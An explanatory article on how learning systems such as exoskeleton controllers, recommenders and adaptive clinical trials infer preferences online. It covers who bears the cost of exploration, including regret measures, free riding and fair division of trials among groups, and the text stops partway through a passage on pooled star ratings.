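# Who pays for an AI's mistakes while it is still learning a user's preferences

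## How does an AI learn what a user wants while it is already serving them?

Online preference inference means estimating what a user wants from that user's reactions while the system is running. Engineers use it when nobody can write down in advance what the user wants, for example how hard a powered leg brace should push or which films belong on a home screen. The system has to act before it knows what the user likes, and it finds out mostly by acting. Some of its actions will therefore suit the user badly, and the user usually bears the loss.

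A walking exoskeleton is a motorised frame that straps to the body and helps the wearer walk. In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025) had eight healthy people walk on a treadmill wearing one that pushes at the hips. Six numbers define each pattern of assistance: how strong the push gets in each direction, when in the stride it peaks, and how quickly it builds. Each participant walked for 20 seconds with one pattern, 5 seconds without help and 20 seconds with another pattern, then answered "Do you prefer A or B?" Software used each answer to update its estimate of that person's preferences and pick the next pair. After twelve questions, it chose a final pattern.

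Twelve rounds at that pace take nine minutes of walking, and for four of those minutes the participant was using a pattern they later rejected. This did little harm because the volunteers were healthy and the researchers kept the forces low for comfort. The procedure would be much the same for choosing a drug dose instead of a push, but a rejected dose can do real damage.

### The learning loop

A setting is an option the system can try, and an exposure is one occasion on which a user experiences a setting. The loop starts from a prior, which is what the system assumes about a user before receiving any feedback from them. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) start a different hip exoskeleton with a prior that gives every setting the same expected value, zero. The prior also assumes smoothness, meaning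 that settings with similar numbers should feel similar, so an answer about one is also evidence about its neighbours. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each setting a best estimate of its value and a margin of uncertainty.

Without some assumption of this kind, an AI could not learn what a user wants, because the user can try only a small fraction of the options. In *ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020), each of the three participants walked in 40 of the 1,750 possible gaits for a full lower-body exoskeleton.

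The software of Liu and colleagues then scores each candidate setting by adding its estimated value to its uncertainty multiplied by a weight, and picks the setting with the highest score. Suppose, using invented numbers, that setting P has an estimated value of 0.60 and an uncertainty of 0.05, while setting Q has 0.50 and 0.20. With a weight of 1, Q wins by 0.70 to 0.65, so the wearer gets Q even though its estimated value is lower. With a weight of 0.5, P wins by 0.625 to 0.60. The software picks two settings per round, one using a larger weight and one using a smaller weight, so each pair has a riskier setting and a safer one.

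Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, get a similar effect with an algorithm that randomly picks one version of the user's preferences that is still plausible given the answers so far, then applies the setting that would be best if that version were true. Early on, the plausible versions differ a lot, so the algorithm tries a wide range of settings. The settings vary less later, when the plausible versions mostly agree.

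Then the user has to use the setting for a while. This is the step that burdens the user, and it is hard to avoid because someone wearing an exoskeleton can't judge a torque curve from a description. In *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, Baek, Park and Kim (2026) therefore measure their feedback budget in exposures to settings rather than answers.

After the exposure, the user responds, usually by saying which of two settings is better (a pairwise comparison). Tucker and colleagues asked wearers to compare each trial only with the previous one, since people had trouble remembering more than two, and also let them suggest a longer or shorter step. Liu and colleagues counted an answer of "no preference" as one vote for each setting, which leaves the estimated values unchanged but lowers the uncertainty.

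Finally, the software updates its estimates to find values that make all the answers so far likely without straying too far from the prior, then chooses again. Liu and colleagues stopped after 20 rounds. Their schedule shrinks the exploration coefficient (the weight is its square root) by only one percent per round, so the coefficient ended at about 82 percent of its starting value. If the choices become less exploratory over such a session, it is mainly because the uncertainty has fallen.

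### Exploration, exploitation and regret

Exploitation means using the setting that looks best on present evidence, and exploration means trying a setting that looks worse, partly to learn about it. In the invented example above, choosing P is exploitation and choosing Q is exploration. The mathematical model of this situation is the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and can learn their value only by trying them. The name comes from slot machines, also called one-armed bandits. A gambler faces a row of them, doesn't know which pays best, and pays for every pull. When the only feedback is which of two options won, researchers call the problem a dueling bandit.

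Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course materials, explains that a system that only exploits what it has learned may never find a better option, while one that only explores wastes trials on poor options. Some exploration is provably necessary, but how much a user undergoes depends largely on the designers' goal. Tucker and colleagues wanted to find each wearer's favourite gait, so their algorithm soon concentrates on promising gaits. Li and colleagues wanted to map the wearer's likes and dislikes across the whole range of gaits, which serves the science of walking at least as much as the wearer. They acknowledge that exploring the entire range may repeatedly expose users to gaits that feel unsafe or uncomfortable, so they built their algorithm to learn which gaits those are and mostly avoid them.

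The standard measure of the damage is regret: the total shortfall between what a user received and what the best setting would have given. Write f(x) for the value of setting x to this user and x* for the best setting. For a round in which the user tries A and B, Liu and colleagues define regret as

2f(x*) − f(A) − f(B),

and add this up over all rounds. If the best setting is worth 0.8, A is worth 0.7 and B is worth 0.5, the round costs 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4.

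Regret can also be defined in other ways, and the choice determines which of the AI's mistakes are counted. The Stanford materials distinguish strong regret, which counts only the worse of the two options in a round, from weak regret, which counts only the better one. Weak regret makes sense for a list of films, where the viewer can ignore a bad suggestion, but it makes little sense for an exoskeleton, because the wearer has to walk in both settings. If a round paired the best setting with a miserable one, its weak regret would be zero.

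Theorists usually count an algorithm as successful if its average regret per round tends to zero as the rounds go on indefinitely. That standard is of little use to a person who uses the device for only twenty rounds. Nobody observes f directly, so in trials with people, researchers tend to report something else, such as how often the user picks the final setting over a random one. This is evidence about the result of the learning, but not about what the user went through during it.

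### How much one answer is worth

People answer inconsistently, especially when two settings feel alike, so the software needs a model of how answers relate to values. A common one is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((f(A) − f(B))/σ).

Here σ measures how noisy the user's judgement is, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If A and B are equally good, the formula gives Φ(0) = 0.5. The larger the difference relative to the noise, the closer the probability gets to 1.

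In simulations where values ran from 0 to 1, Baek and colleagues set σ to 0.20. Take f(A) = 0.7 and f(B) = 0.5 again. The difference is 0.2, so the probability that the user prefers A is Φ(0.2/0.20) = Φ(1), or about 84 percent. Roughly one time in six the user will name the worse setting. (Some papers write √2σ in the denominator. They let σ stand for the noise in judging a single setting, and a comparison involves two such judgements.)

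Suppose the system has established that the two settings differ by 0.2 but not which is better. One answer in favour of A takes it from even odds to 84 percent confidence in A. A second takes it to about 97 percent, if the errors are independent. If the second answer favours B instead, the system is back at even odds after four exposures for the user. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) identifies the small amount of information in each comparison as an important limitation of comparisons in general.

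Users also say "no difference", and the model that Baek and colleagues fitted to real answers includes a band for ties. With their threshold of 0.15, it predicts A about 60 percent of the time, a tie 36 percent and B 4 percent for the same pair. They tested this model and how well it carries over from one walking speed or load to another. They ran the full loop only in simulation; in the trials with people, participants' answers did not affect the order of settings.

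These percentages are rough for any particular person. Baek et al. and Li et al. both fixed the noise level in advance instead of estimating it from the user, so the system gives too much weight to answers from a wearer who is less consistent than that level implies.

A more important limitation for the question of who bears the AI's mistakes is that the formula uses only the difference between f(A) and f(B). Values of 0.7 and 0.5 give the same prediction as 0.3 and 0.1, so a user can keep choosing the less bad of two options without the comparisons alone revealing that both hurt. Li and colleagues therefore also had wearers grade each gait on a four-point scale, with the bottom grade for gaits so unsafe or uncomfortable that the wearer never wanted to repeat them.

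### Three kinds of error

A bad experience doesn't prove that the system misread the user. It can come from any of these:

- A wrong guess about what the user wants. The wearer likes a gentle push and the software settles on a strong one.
- A right guess, badly carried out. The wearer likes a strong push late in the stride and the software orders exactly that, but the push arrives weak or early.
- A wrong belief about what a setting does. The wearer wants to tire less, the software has that right, and it wrongly expects an early push to save energy.

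Only a wrong guess about what the user wants is a failure of preference inference, though all of these errors appear in the same trials. Bad execution is common enough in exoskeletons that the field designs its software around it. The survey *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates a high-level controller, which decides what help to give, from a low-level controller, which has to deliver it. It cites a case in which straps and soft tissue absorbed about 55 percent of the device's work as the load came on and returned most of it later, which delayed the help at the ankle. A wearer who disliked the result would have been reacting to that delay, not to the setting the software chose.

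An AI's wrong beliefs about what its actions do are harder to distinguish from its wrong guesses about what the user wants. Bıyık separates the two in theory, using a reward function to describe what the user wants and a transition model to describe what an action leads to. The exoskeleton methods above mostly learn how much a person likes each setting without modeling what it does to their body. When a wearer rejects a pattern, the software can't determine whether the pattern failed to produce an effect they wanted or succeeded in producing one they didn't.

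Measuring effects doesn't replace asking. Tucker and colleagues recorded how much energy their participants burned while using an exoskeleton, but found that this didn't indicate what they preferred, because the exoskeleton did the walking. With drug doses, however, the patient and doctor often agree on the aim but don't know what the dose will do to that patient, so much of the medical evidence concerns effects and bears on preferences only indirectly.

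The distinction matters because asking more questions will correct a wrong guess about what the user wants but won't fix a loose strap. If the strap slips during pattern A and the user chooses B because of it, the system still records that choice as a preference for B.

### The costs and the possible payers

Regret covers only part of the loss. Exploration cost is everything lost because the system is still learning, and it includes:

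- Poor outcomes: less help, or a worse result, than the best setting would have given.
- Discomfort or injury during an exposure.
- The effort of giving feedback. Liu and colleagues gave their participants, who averaged 25 years of age, a five-minute break for every 15 minutes of walking, and kept each day under two hours. A frail patient has less to spend.
- Money, for equipment, staff and sessions.
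- Benefit lost through excess caution. All eight wearers in the trial by Ramella and colleagues ended up near the early edge of the permitted range for one of the timings. They may have liked a still earlier push, which the limits kept them from trying.

An AI's mistakes most obviously affect the current user, who feels them or sees them on a screen. Designers can shift some of the trials to earlier users. Some exoskeleton methods train a model on comparisons from many people before a new wearer arrives, so the new wearer needs fewer trials, though the survey by Liu and colleagues notes that collecting those comparisons is expensive. Clinicians and carers spend time supervising sessions or retuning a device by hand. Learning can also save them work. With the exoskeleton that Tucker and colleagues used, the alternative was for an operator to pick the patient's gait from a library. Bystanders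 rarely figure in these trials, which take place largely on treadmills, but someone walking beside a wearer who stumbles is also at risk.

Exploration can also hurt the operator, the company or institution that runs the system. Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn*, an article about film recommendations, points out that exploration shows people irrelevant options and can lose the service customers. Operators therefore often favour short-term satisfaction and neglect exploration. This protects today's users from bad suggestions, but the system keeps offering what it already knows they like, and they miss other things they would have liked.

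## Can it learn without making mistakes at someone's expense?

An AI generally can't learn without making mistakes at someone's expense, though a good method can keep them few. William R. Thompson posed the problem in 1933 for patients who each receive one of two treatments before anyone knows which is better. He proposed giving the next patient treatment 1 with a probability equal to the current probability that it is the better treatment. If the results so far make that 90 percent likely, the next patient still has a 10 percent chance of getting treatment 2. Thompson expected to save some patients this way, though not all, and Berry (2025), in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, quotes his hope for a "considerable saving of individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment". The exoskeleton algorithm of Tucker and colleagues makes its random picks on the same principle.

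Berry gives the number of successes doctors can expect when they choose between two treatments for 100 patients, if each treatment's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Doctors who ignore the results as they come in can expect 50 successes, while doctors who know from the start which treatment is better can expect about 66.7. The best possible learning strategy gets 64.9, so having to learn which treatment is better still means about 1.7 fewer successes per hundred patients.

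### Why every option needs repeated trials

Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2020), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, prove a lower bound on the number of trials. Take a learner that relies only on its own trials, and suppose that on every possible problem its regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(1−ε), for some ε above zero. Then it must try every option, including the bad ones, a number of times at least proportional to log T. (The theorem exempts problems where the best option already gives the highest possible payoff every time, since nothing could beat it.)

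An invented example shows why. Setting A succeeds 60 percent of the time, and the system has enough data to be sure of this. Setting B is new. In the bad world B succeeds 40 percent of the time, and in the good world 80 percent. You can imitate the good world by taking results from the bad one and replacing each, with probability 2/3, by a certain success:

1/3 × 0.4 + 2/3 × 1 = 0.8.

So each trial of B in the good world has at least a one-in-three chance of giving the same result as in the bad world, and the chance that n trials all match is at least (1/3)^n. A learner that would abandon B after those results in the bad world will also abandon it in the good one, and from then on it will lose 0.2 successes per round.

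Let X be the average number of times the learner tries B in the bad world. The proof by Jung and colleagues shows that in at least one of the two worlds its regret is at least

(0.2 × T/4) × (1/3)^X.

If X stays fixed, this grows in proportion to T. To keep it to T^(1−ε), the factor (1/3)^X must shrink as fast as T^(−ε), so X must grow at least as fast as ε log T / log 3.

Going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles log T, so over a long service life the required trials become a tiny share of all uses. The multiplier in front of log T rises as the options get closer in value, because similar options are harder to tell apart, but each mistaken trial then does less harm.

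### What happens to a system that never explores

Suppose that B really does succeed 80 percent of the time, and that the system tries it once and drops it if that trial fails. The trial fails with probability 0.2. From then on the user gets A and loses 0.2 successes per use, so the expected loss over 1,000 uses is about

0.2 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 40.

If B really succeeds only 40 percent of the time, twenty trials of it cost 20 × 0.2 = 4.

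The expected loss of 40 successes averages an 80 percent chance that the user loses nothing and a 20 percent chance that they lose about 200, probably without ever finding out. If the system instead tries B twenty times and drops it only if it succeeds fewer than twelve times, the risk of wrongly dropping the better setting falls from 20 percent to about 1 percent, and the expected loss falls to about 2.

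The opposite mistake, keeping a poor setting, is less serious. A setting that works 40 percent of the time has about a 6 percent chance of reaching twelve successes in twenty by luck, but the system will see more failures as it keeps using the setting, and can then switch. If it wrongly drops a good setting, it gets no more data about that setting and can't discover the error.

Researchers use "greedy" for a system that only exploits. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) proves exactly when such a system succeeds if the list of possible worlds is finite. The system risks getting stuck on an inferior option forever whenever the list contains a "decoy", a world in which that option is the best one and gives the same average reward as it does in reality. In the example, the bad world is a decoy for the good one. A is the best choice in the bad world and succeeds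 60 percent of the time in both, so no amount of experience with A can reveal that the system is in the good world.

The chance of getting stuck can be very small, and their proof covers a system that starts with one trial of each option. But they find that decoys are very common, including in almost all problems where the system assumes only that similar settings have similar values. So this smoothness assumption, which the exoskeleton methods rely on, doesn't make greedy choice safe.

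### When deliberate exploration is unnecessary

One exception is when designers already know how the options' success rates are related, though few products come with this information. If they knew that the success rates of A and B add up to 140 percent and saw A succeed 60 percent of the time, they would know, without anyone trying B, that it succeeds 80 percent of the time. Slivkins and colleagues show that greedy choice works in such cases because the problem is easy, and that any reasonable algorithm would work too.

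Variety among users is a more practical exception. Suppose a clinic has two drugs, and drug 2 looks worse for most patients but better for young, heavy ones. Those patients get drug 2 for their own sake, and their results improve the estimates for everyone else. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, prove that greedy choice can then do as well as any algorithm in the long run, up to a constant factor. Their proof needs several conditions:

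- There are two options.
- A stream of different people arrives, each drawn independently from the same population.
- The benefit of each option follows a linear formula in people's measured traits (or a standard extension of one), and the formula is the same for everyone.
- However one splits the population by a weighted score of those traits, the people on each side still vary in every trait.

With more options or less variety, greedy choice succeeds only with some probability. Bastani and colleagues therefore offer an algorithm that starts greedy, checks whether its estimates are improving at the expected rate, and explores only if they aren't. They also cite an experiment by Bietti and colleagues in which greedy choice had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets.

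Other proofs relax some conditions and add others. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) describes a result by Kannan and colleagues in which greedy regret grows roughly as √T even if an adversary chooses the data describing users and options, provided small random noise then perturbs it. The paper's own analysis assumes that this data comes from a fixed distribution with similar noise, and averages over a prior. Under these assumptions, greedy choice nearly matches the best algorithm for each problem, with regret of at most roughly T^(1/3). All of these results use linear formulas. Slivkins and colleagues find that if the system assumes only smoothness, greedy choice fails on almost all problems, even when users vary.

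Under these conditions, some users still get the wrong option because early estimates are poor. But the system never gives anyone an option that looks worse for them so that somebody else can benefit later. Raghavan and colleagues treat exploration as a burden placed on the present user for the benefit of future users, and greedy choice removes that burden.

A good prior also helps. Return to A and B, and suppose the system begins 90 percent confident that it is in the good world. A failed trial is three times as likely in the bad world (60 percent against 20), so one failure cuts the odds from 9 to 1 down to 3 to 1. B's expected success rate is then

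0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7,

which still beats A, so even a greedy system keeps using B. Starting from even odds, the same failure would bring B down to 0.5, and the system would drop it. If it started only 10 percent confident in the good world, it would rate B at 0.44 and never try it at all.

This is consistent with the lower bound, which applies to a learner that must do well on every possible problem. A learner with a strong prior does somewhat worse on problems its designers thought unlikely. If the prior comes from other people's results, a user with unusual tastes is most likely to be worse off.

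### One user with rare, serious decisions

These exceptions do little to help someone choosing a treatment for a serious illness, or a setting for an implant that doctors can seldom adjust. Their traits change little between decisions, so the neglected option has little chance to look best. Some things do vary, such as fatigue or walking speed, but Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy choice can still fail when circumstances vary in only a few respects. If the condition is rare, there may also be too few earlier cases for a good prior.

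The basic bandit model fits medicine badly too. It assumes that today's choice doesn't change tomorrow's options or their payoffs, which is false for surgery or a drug with permanent side effects. Its simplest medical version also assumes that doctors see each outcome before making the next decision, but with a slow disease they may have to choose again before they know whether the last choice worked.

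The value of exploring also depends on how many choices remain, as Berry illustrates with a trial of four patients. Treatment 1 has succeeded once and failed once, and nobody has tried treatment 2. If every success rate was equally likely at the start, both treatments now offer the third patient a 50 percent chance. The best strategy gives that patient treatment 2, because the result will be more useful in choosing a treatment for the fourth. This raises the fourth patient's chance to about 58 percent, against 55 percent if the third had received treatment 1, without lowering the third patient's own chance. The fourth patient then gets whichever treatment looks better, because nobody is left to benefit from the information.

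A system with few decisions left should explore less and accept a larger chance of never finding the best option. *A Bayesian adaptive design for clinical trials in rare diseases* applies the same reasoning to whole trials. When a trial includes a large share of the people with a disease, few others remain to benefit from its findings, so the priority should be treating the participants well.

Berry takes this furthest for Tay–Sachs disease, a fatal genetic disorder that affects fewer than 50 newborns a year in the United States. He would give each new therapy to all available patients until the death rate shows that it is no better than current care. That is reasonable when current care can't save the patient, but it would be poor advice for someone whose treatment works tolerably well and who could lose a great deal from a bad trial.

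### What it costs to learn only from comparisons

The calculations above assume that the system sees whether each trial succeeded. Many of the exoskeleton systems only ask which of two settings the wearer prefers. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, prove that finding a nearly optimal option takes the same number of comparisons as numerical scores, up to a constant multiplier and slowly growing factors, even though a comparison seems to give much less information than a score. The result does not account for each comparison exposing the wearer to two settings, unless the system reuses the previous setting as one side of the next pair.

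Earlier guarantees were much worse because lopsided comparisons provide little information. If one setting is far better, the user will almost certainly choose it, so the choice barely shows how large the difference is. Earlier bounds contained the square of a number that measures this effect and exceeds 22,000 when values range from −5 to 5. The algorithm of Kayal and colleagues removes this number from the long-run bound by working in stages. Within each stage, it picks the pair whose comparison is most uncertain. At the end of each stage, it discards settings that are unlikely to be the best, so later pairs are closer in value and the user's choices are more informative.

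This is hard on the user early on. Within a stage, the algorithm ignores how good the remaining settings look, and the first stage, before it has discarded anything, lasts about √T comparisons. By the formula for stage lengths, a session of 20 comparisons would have stages of 5, 10 and 5, so the second round of discards would come only after the 15th comparison. The guarantee holds only when T is large enough. In simulations, including one that used Yelp ratings of 275 restaurants, regret began high and fell sharply at the end of each stage. Kayal and colleagues argue that no algorithm could do much better, but they present the argument as informal because the known limit for numerical scores assumes a different kind of noise.

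### Users who are still finding out what they like

All of this assumes that the user has fixed preferences and knows them, even if their answers are noisy. But someone new to a video app doesn't yet know which kinds of video they will enjoy. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) models a user who accepts a recommendation unless some other option already seems clearly better, and who updates their opinion only after trying what they accept. The system sees what the user accepts and rejects, but not how much they enjoy anything.

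Let δ be the probability of naming the wrong option as the user's favourite. A system that sees the user's actual enjoyment needs a number of interactions proportional to log(1/δ), so cutting δ from 10 percent to 1 percent doubles the number. Yao and colleagues show that without this information, the number grows in proportion to 1/δ for a user with a standard tendency to explore, so the same improvement takes ten times as many interactions. They prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. A user may reject something after a bad first experience, even though they would have come to love it. They don't try it again, so their opinion doesn't improve, and the system can't distinguish this rejection from a well-informed one.

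Their algorithm therefore spends its first phase letting the user gain experience with the options. It recommends each option until the user turns it down, then moves to the next, cycling through them repeatedly. It treats a rejection as final only in the second phase. In simulations with five options and a 1 percent error target, it took 940 recommendations on average and found the favourite every time. A leading algorithm that assumes stable feedback took 1,153 and was right 95.9 percent of the time, short of its 99 percent target. With 100 options, halving the permitted error from 1 percent to 0.5 percent increased the number of recommendations from about 20,000 to about 40,000.

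The simulated users accepted almost everything the algorithm offered, so the main harm to them was sitting through things they liked less than their favourite. That may be tolerable with short videos, where an "option" stands for a whole category, but nobody could ask it of a patient trying stimulation settings. The 1/δ result also doesn't transfer directly to devices on which users compare settings, because there the two settings being compared are at least known. But a first-time exoskeleton wearer may also misjudge an unfamiliar gait, and asking them before they have had time to adapt would record that misjudgement as a preference.

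## When many users share one learning system, who bears the cost?

When many people use the same system, what it learns from one can spare another a bad trial. If a clinic's early patients have shown that a dose does nothing, later patients needn't take it. Sharing can therefore cut the total number of bad trials, but the people who go through the rest may not be the ones who benefit.

### Free riding

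A free rider benefits from other users' trials without bearing a share of the losses from exploring. Jung and colleagues compare two people who face the same options. One learns only from their own trials, so their regret must grow at least in proportion to log t, where t is the number of rounds so far. The other also watches the first person, and Jung and colleagues prove that this free rider's regret can stay below a fixed ceiling, however long the two continue.

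This works because the free rider's chance of misjudging an option falls exponentially with the number of trials they can observe. That number grows like log t, so the chance of a mistake falls like a power of t. Suppose it is 1/t² in round t. The expected number of mistakes over all rounds is then

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …,

which never exceeds 1.65.

The free rider may be able to identify the best option without seeing any results, just by counting how often the self-reliant person chooses each one. If the self-reliant person's average regret tends to zero, they must be choosing the best option most of the time.

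Free riding is harder when people want different things. In a second model, each diner gives their own weights to a restaurant's features, such as noise or decor. The free rider then has to know the other diners' weights and how much they enjoyed their meals. The proof also requires that the free rider's own weights be a suitable combination of the others', so someone with unusual tastes may have to do their own exploring.

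People who respond differently from those who took part in the trials therefore don't benefit from being spared them. Chien, Deliu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* that women suffer notably more adverse drug reactions than men, yet few trials examine sex differences.

### Dividing the trials between groups

When a single operator runs the system, the software chooses who tries what, so users can free ride without deciding to. Under international guidelines for medical research, burdens and benefits should be distributed equitably among the people studied, but Chien and colleagues argue that current guidelines don't deal adequately with adaptive trials or machine learning.

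Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, offer a precise definition of a fair division. Users belong to groups, and in the simplest version of the model an option is worth the same to everyone, but some options are closed to some groups. For example, a drug might be unsafe for patients with kidney disease. A group's regret is the total shortfall of its own members, each compared with the best option open to them. The group's gain from sharing is

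gain = (regret if the group learned alone − regret in the shared system) / log T,

in the limit as the number of rounds T grows. Learning alone means using the best possible algorithm on that group's data only.

They then score each policy by its Nash social welfare, the sum of the logarithms of the groups' gains. A gain of zero counts as minus infinity, so a policy that leaves any group with nothing gets the worst possible score. The policy with the highest score is the Nash solution, after the mathematician John Nash, who showed in 1950 that only this rule meets four conditions:

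- No other feasible plan is better for some group and at least as good for the rest.
- Groups in identical positions get identical gains.
- Changing the unit that measures one group's gain doesn't change the plan.
- Removing rejected plans from the menu doesn't change the choice.

A simplified version of their main example shows how this differs from minimising total regret. Suppose both groups can try a poor option, and 100 trials are enough to rule it out for both. Each trial by group A adds 0.1 to its regret, because A's best option is only slightly better. Each trial by group B adds 0.4, because B has a much better alternative. If each group learned alone, A's total regret would be 10 and B's would be 40.

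The plan with the lowest total loss runs all 100 trials on A. A still loses 10, so it gains nothing from sharing, while B's loss falls from 40 to zero.

To find the Nash solution, let n be the number of trials that B takes. A then gains 0.1n and B gains 0.4(100 − n). Maximising the sum of the logarithms is the same as maximising the product,

0.04 × n × (100 − n),

which is largest at n = 50. A pays 5 and B pays 20.

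Baek and Farias prove that if one group's best available option is worse than every other group's, any policy that minimises total regret in the long run leaves that group with no gain. This group does the exploring because it has the least to lose from each trial.

This imbalance can arise without anyone programming it in. UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard algorithm, scores each option by its estimated value plus a bonus for uncertainty, as the exoskeleton software of Liu and colleagues does. While the poor option goes untested, its bonus slowly rises. Because A's best option is worth less than B's, the poor option's score reaches the value of A's best option first, and a member of A tries it. That trial shrinks the bonus, so the score almost never rises high enough for a member of B to try the option.

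### Is the Nash solution fairer?

In the example, the Nash solution raises the total cost from 10 to 25. Other rules divide the 100 trials differently:

| Rule | Trials by A | Trials by B | A pays | B pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 100 | 100 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Least total cost | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Equal burden | 80 | 20 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Nash solution | 50 | 50 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
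| Equal gain | 20 | 80 | 2 | 32 | 34 |

One can object to minimizing total cost because group A supplies all the information and gets nothing in return. The Nash solution reduces A's cost by 5, but the argument against it is that it imposes a cost of 20 on group B to do so. Someone with an even chance of being in either group would expect a cost of 5 under the plan with the lowest total cost and 12.5 under the Nash solution.

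The condition about units makes this objection stronger. If each trial caused B a loss of 4 instead of 0.4, the Nash solution would still split the trials evenly, and B would lose 200 to spare A a loss of 5. That is defensible if nobody can compare A's losses with B's. But if both groups risk the same side effect, the rule leaves out relevant information.

If money can make up for the loss, a better plan than an even split is for A to take all 100 trials and for B to pay A between 5 and 20. Both groups end up better off than under the Nash solution, and the trials still cause a total loss of only 10.

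Whether two groups bear an equal burden depends on whether one counts by group or by person. If group A has ten times as many members as group B, equal totals mean that each member of B bears ten times as much, on average, as each member of A.

The example also exaggerates the conflict, because it assumes that both groups need the same 100 trials. In Baek and Farias's model, a gap four times as wide takes only a sixteenth as many trials to detect. B's gap is four times as wide as A's, so B alone would need about 6 trials and lose 2.5, which leaves it much less to gain from sharing. The Nash solution then gives B only about 3 of the 100 trials, which raises the total loss by about 9 percent but lowers A's loss by only about 3 percent.

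Baek and Farias simulated two groups with gaps of 0.5 and 0.7. After 3,000 rounds, the Nash policy's total regret was 4.7 percent higher than UCB's. They also calculated how much of the total saving from sharing is lost under the Nash solution. On randomly generated problems, the median loss was 7.3 percent with three groups and 1.5 percent with fifty. On problems with a deliberately lopsided structure, it was 33 percent with three groups and 52 percent with fifty.

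Blanchard and Goyal (2025), in *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits*, prefer to minimize the largest regret of any group. In the example, this gives the same answer as equal burden. The two rules can differ when one group's regret can't be reduced, because equal burden would then raise the other groups' regret to match.

Their algorithm keeps a list of options that might still be the best for some group, and spreads trials of those options across the groups as widely as it can. It limits the regret each group can incur in a round of exploring, so a group explores less if the listed options look much worse than its current favourite. Their guarantees hold for a finite number of rounds, unlike the results of Baek and Farias. If all groups can use all options, the worst-off group's regret falls in proportion to the square root of the number of groups, so a hundred groups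 can cut it to about a tenth of what each would face alone. If the groups have no options in common, sharing doesn't help.

### The warfarin calculation

Warfarin is a blood thinner whose correct dose varies up to tenfold between patients, and a wrong dose can cause severe harm. Baek and Farias used records of 5,700 patients from nine countries, whose doctors had found the right dose by trial and error. They sorted doses into low (under 3 mg a day), medium (3 to 7 mg) and high, and fitted a formula that predicts the right category from age, weight, use of another drug and two genetic variants. They then calculated the regret each group would bear if a system had to learn this formula from scratch.

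The figures below are multiples of log T, so they are useful for comparing groups but aren't counts of patients. The dataset's three race groups appear only as A, B and C.

| Group | Learning alone | Least total cost | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race A | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Race B | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
| Race C | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 |
| All races | 179.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 |
| Under 70 | 164.7 | 151.6 | 149.3 |
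| 70 and over | 78.0 | 23.2 | 29.3 |
| All ages | 242.8 | 174.8 | 178.7 |

Races B and C would have similar regret if each learned alone. Under the policy with the lowest total regret, B avoids 93 percent of that regret and C only 10 percent. The Nash solution more than triples C's gain, from 7.6 to 24.6, and reduces B's from 69.2 to 49.4. Total regret rises by only 1 percent. This trade-off is much better than the one in the two-group example, since B's regret rises by about 20 units and C's falls by about 17.

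The system has less freedom to shift the burden of trying doubtful doses between age groups than between racial groups. It uses age to choose the dose, so a patient under 70 never has the same profile as one over 70, and each group's results can help the other only by teaching the system about the general formula. Race isn't in the formula, so patients of different races often share a profile, and the system can choose which of them tries a doubtful dose.

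No patient received a dose from any of these policies. The calculation assumes that the fitted formula is exactly right and that learning continues indefinitely. It also scores a dose only as right or wrong, so an overdose that causes a bleed counts the same as a dose slightly too low. A group with little regret on this measure could still suffer most of the serious harm.

### When other people's data makes things worse

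Baek and Farias find that in their simplest model, the policy that minimizes total losses leaves no group worse off in the long run than it would be alone. But Raghavan and colleagues show that sharing can leave a group worse off over a limited period.

Their example resembles a navigation app that sends drivers over two bridges, one very slightly faster than the other. Some drivers can reach only bridge 1, some only bridge 2, and some can use either. The minority consists of the flexible drivers and those limited to bridge 2. If the minority uses the app alone, the app collects more data on bridge 2. The app runs a version of UCB, and because the bridges are so similar, its choice depends mainly on the bonus for uncertainty. That bonus is larger for bridge 1, which has less data, so the app sends the flexible drivers there.

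When a majority who can reach only bridge 1 joins, the app gets much more data on that bridge and sends the flexible drivers, who are now the minority, over bridge 2 instead. If bridge 2 is slower, the majority's data harms the minority, whose regret grows like √T when it would have stayed below a fixed limit without the majority. If bridge 1 is slower, the majority's data helps the minority by just as much. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always match the better of the two results.

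Baek and Farias reply that the example depends on choosing the bridges to suit a particular T. If the bridges stay fixed while T grows without limit, the harm becomes negligible relative to log T. That answers the mathematical point, but drivers who stop using the app before T gets that large still bear the loss. Raghavan and colleagues also show that the harm essentially disappears if users are varied enough for greedy choice to work well.

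Pooling causes a different problem when groups have opposite tastes. *Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2026) tested this by having people recruited online choose between two paid quizzes and a safe payment. In one version, people under 30 tended to earn more on one quiz and people over 50 on the other. Participants entered one at a time and saw each quiz's average star rating from earlier participants. There were 14 separate sequences, each with 15 younger and 15 older people in random order.

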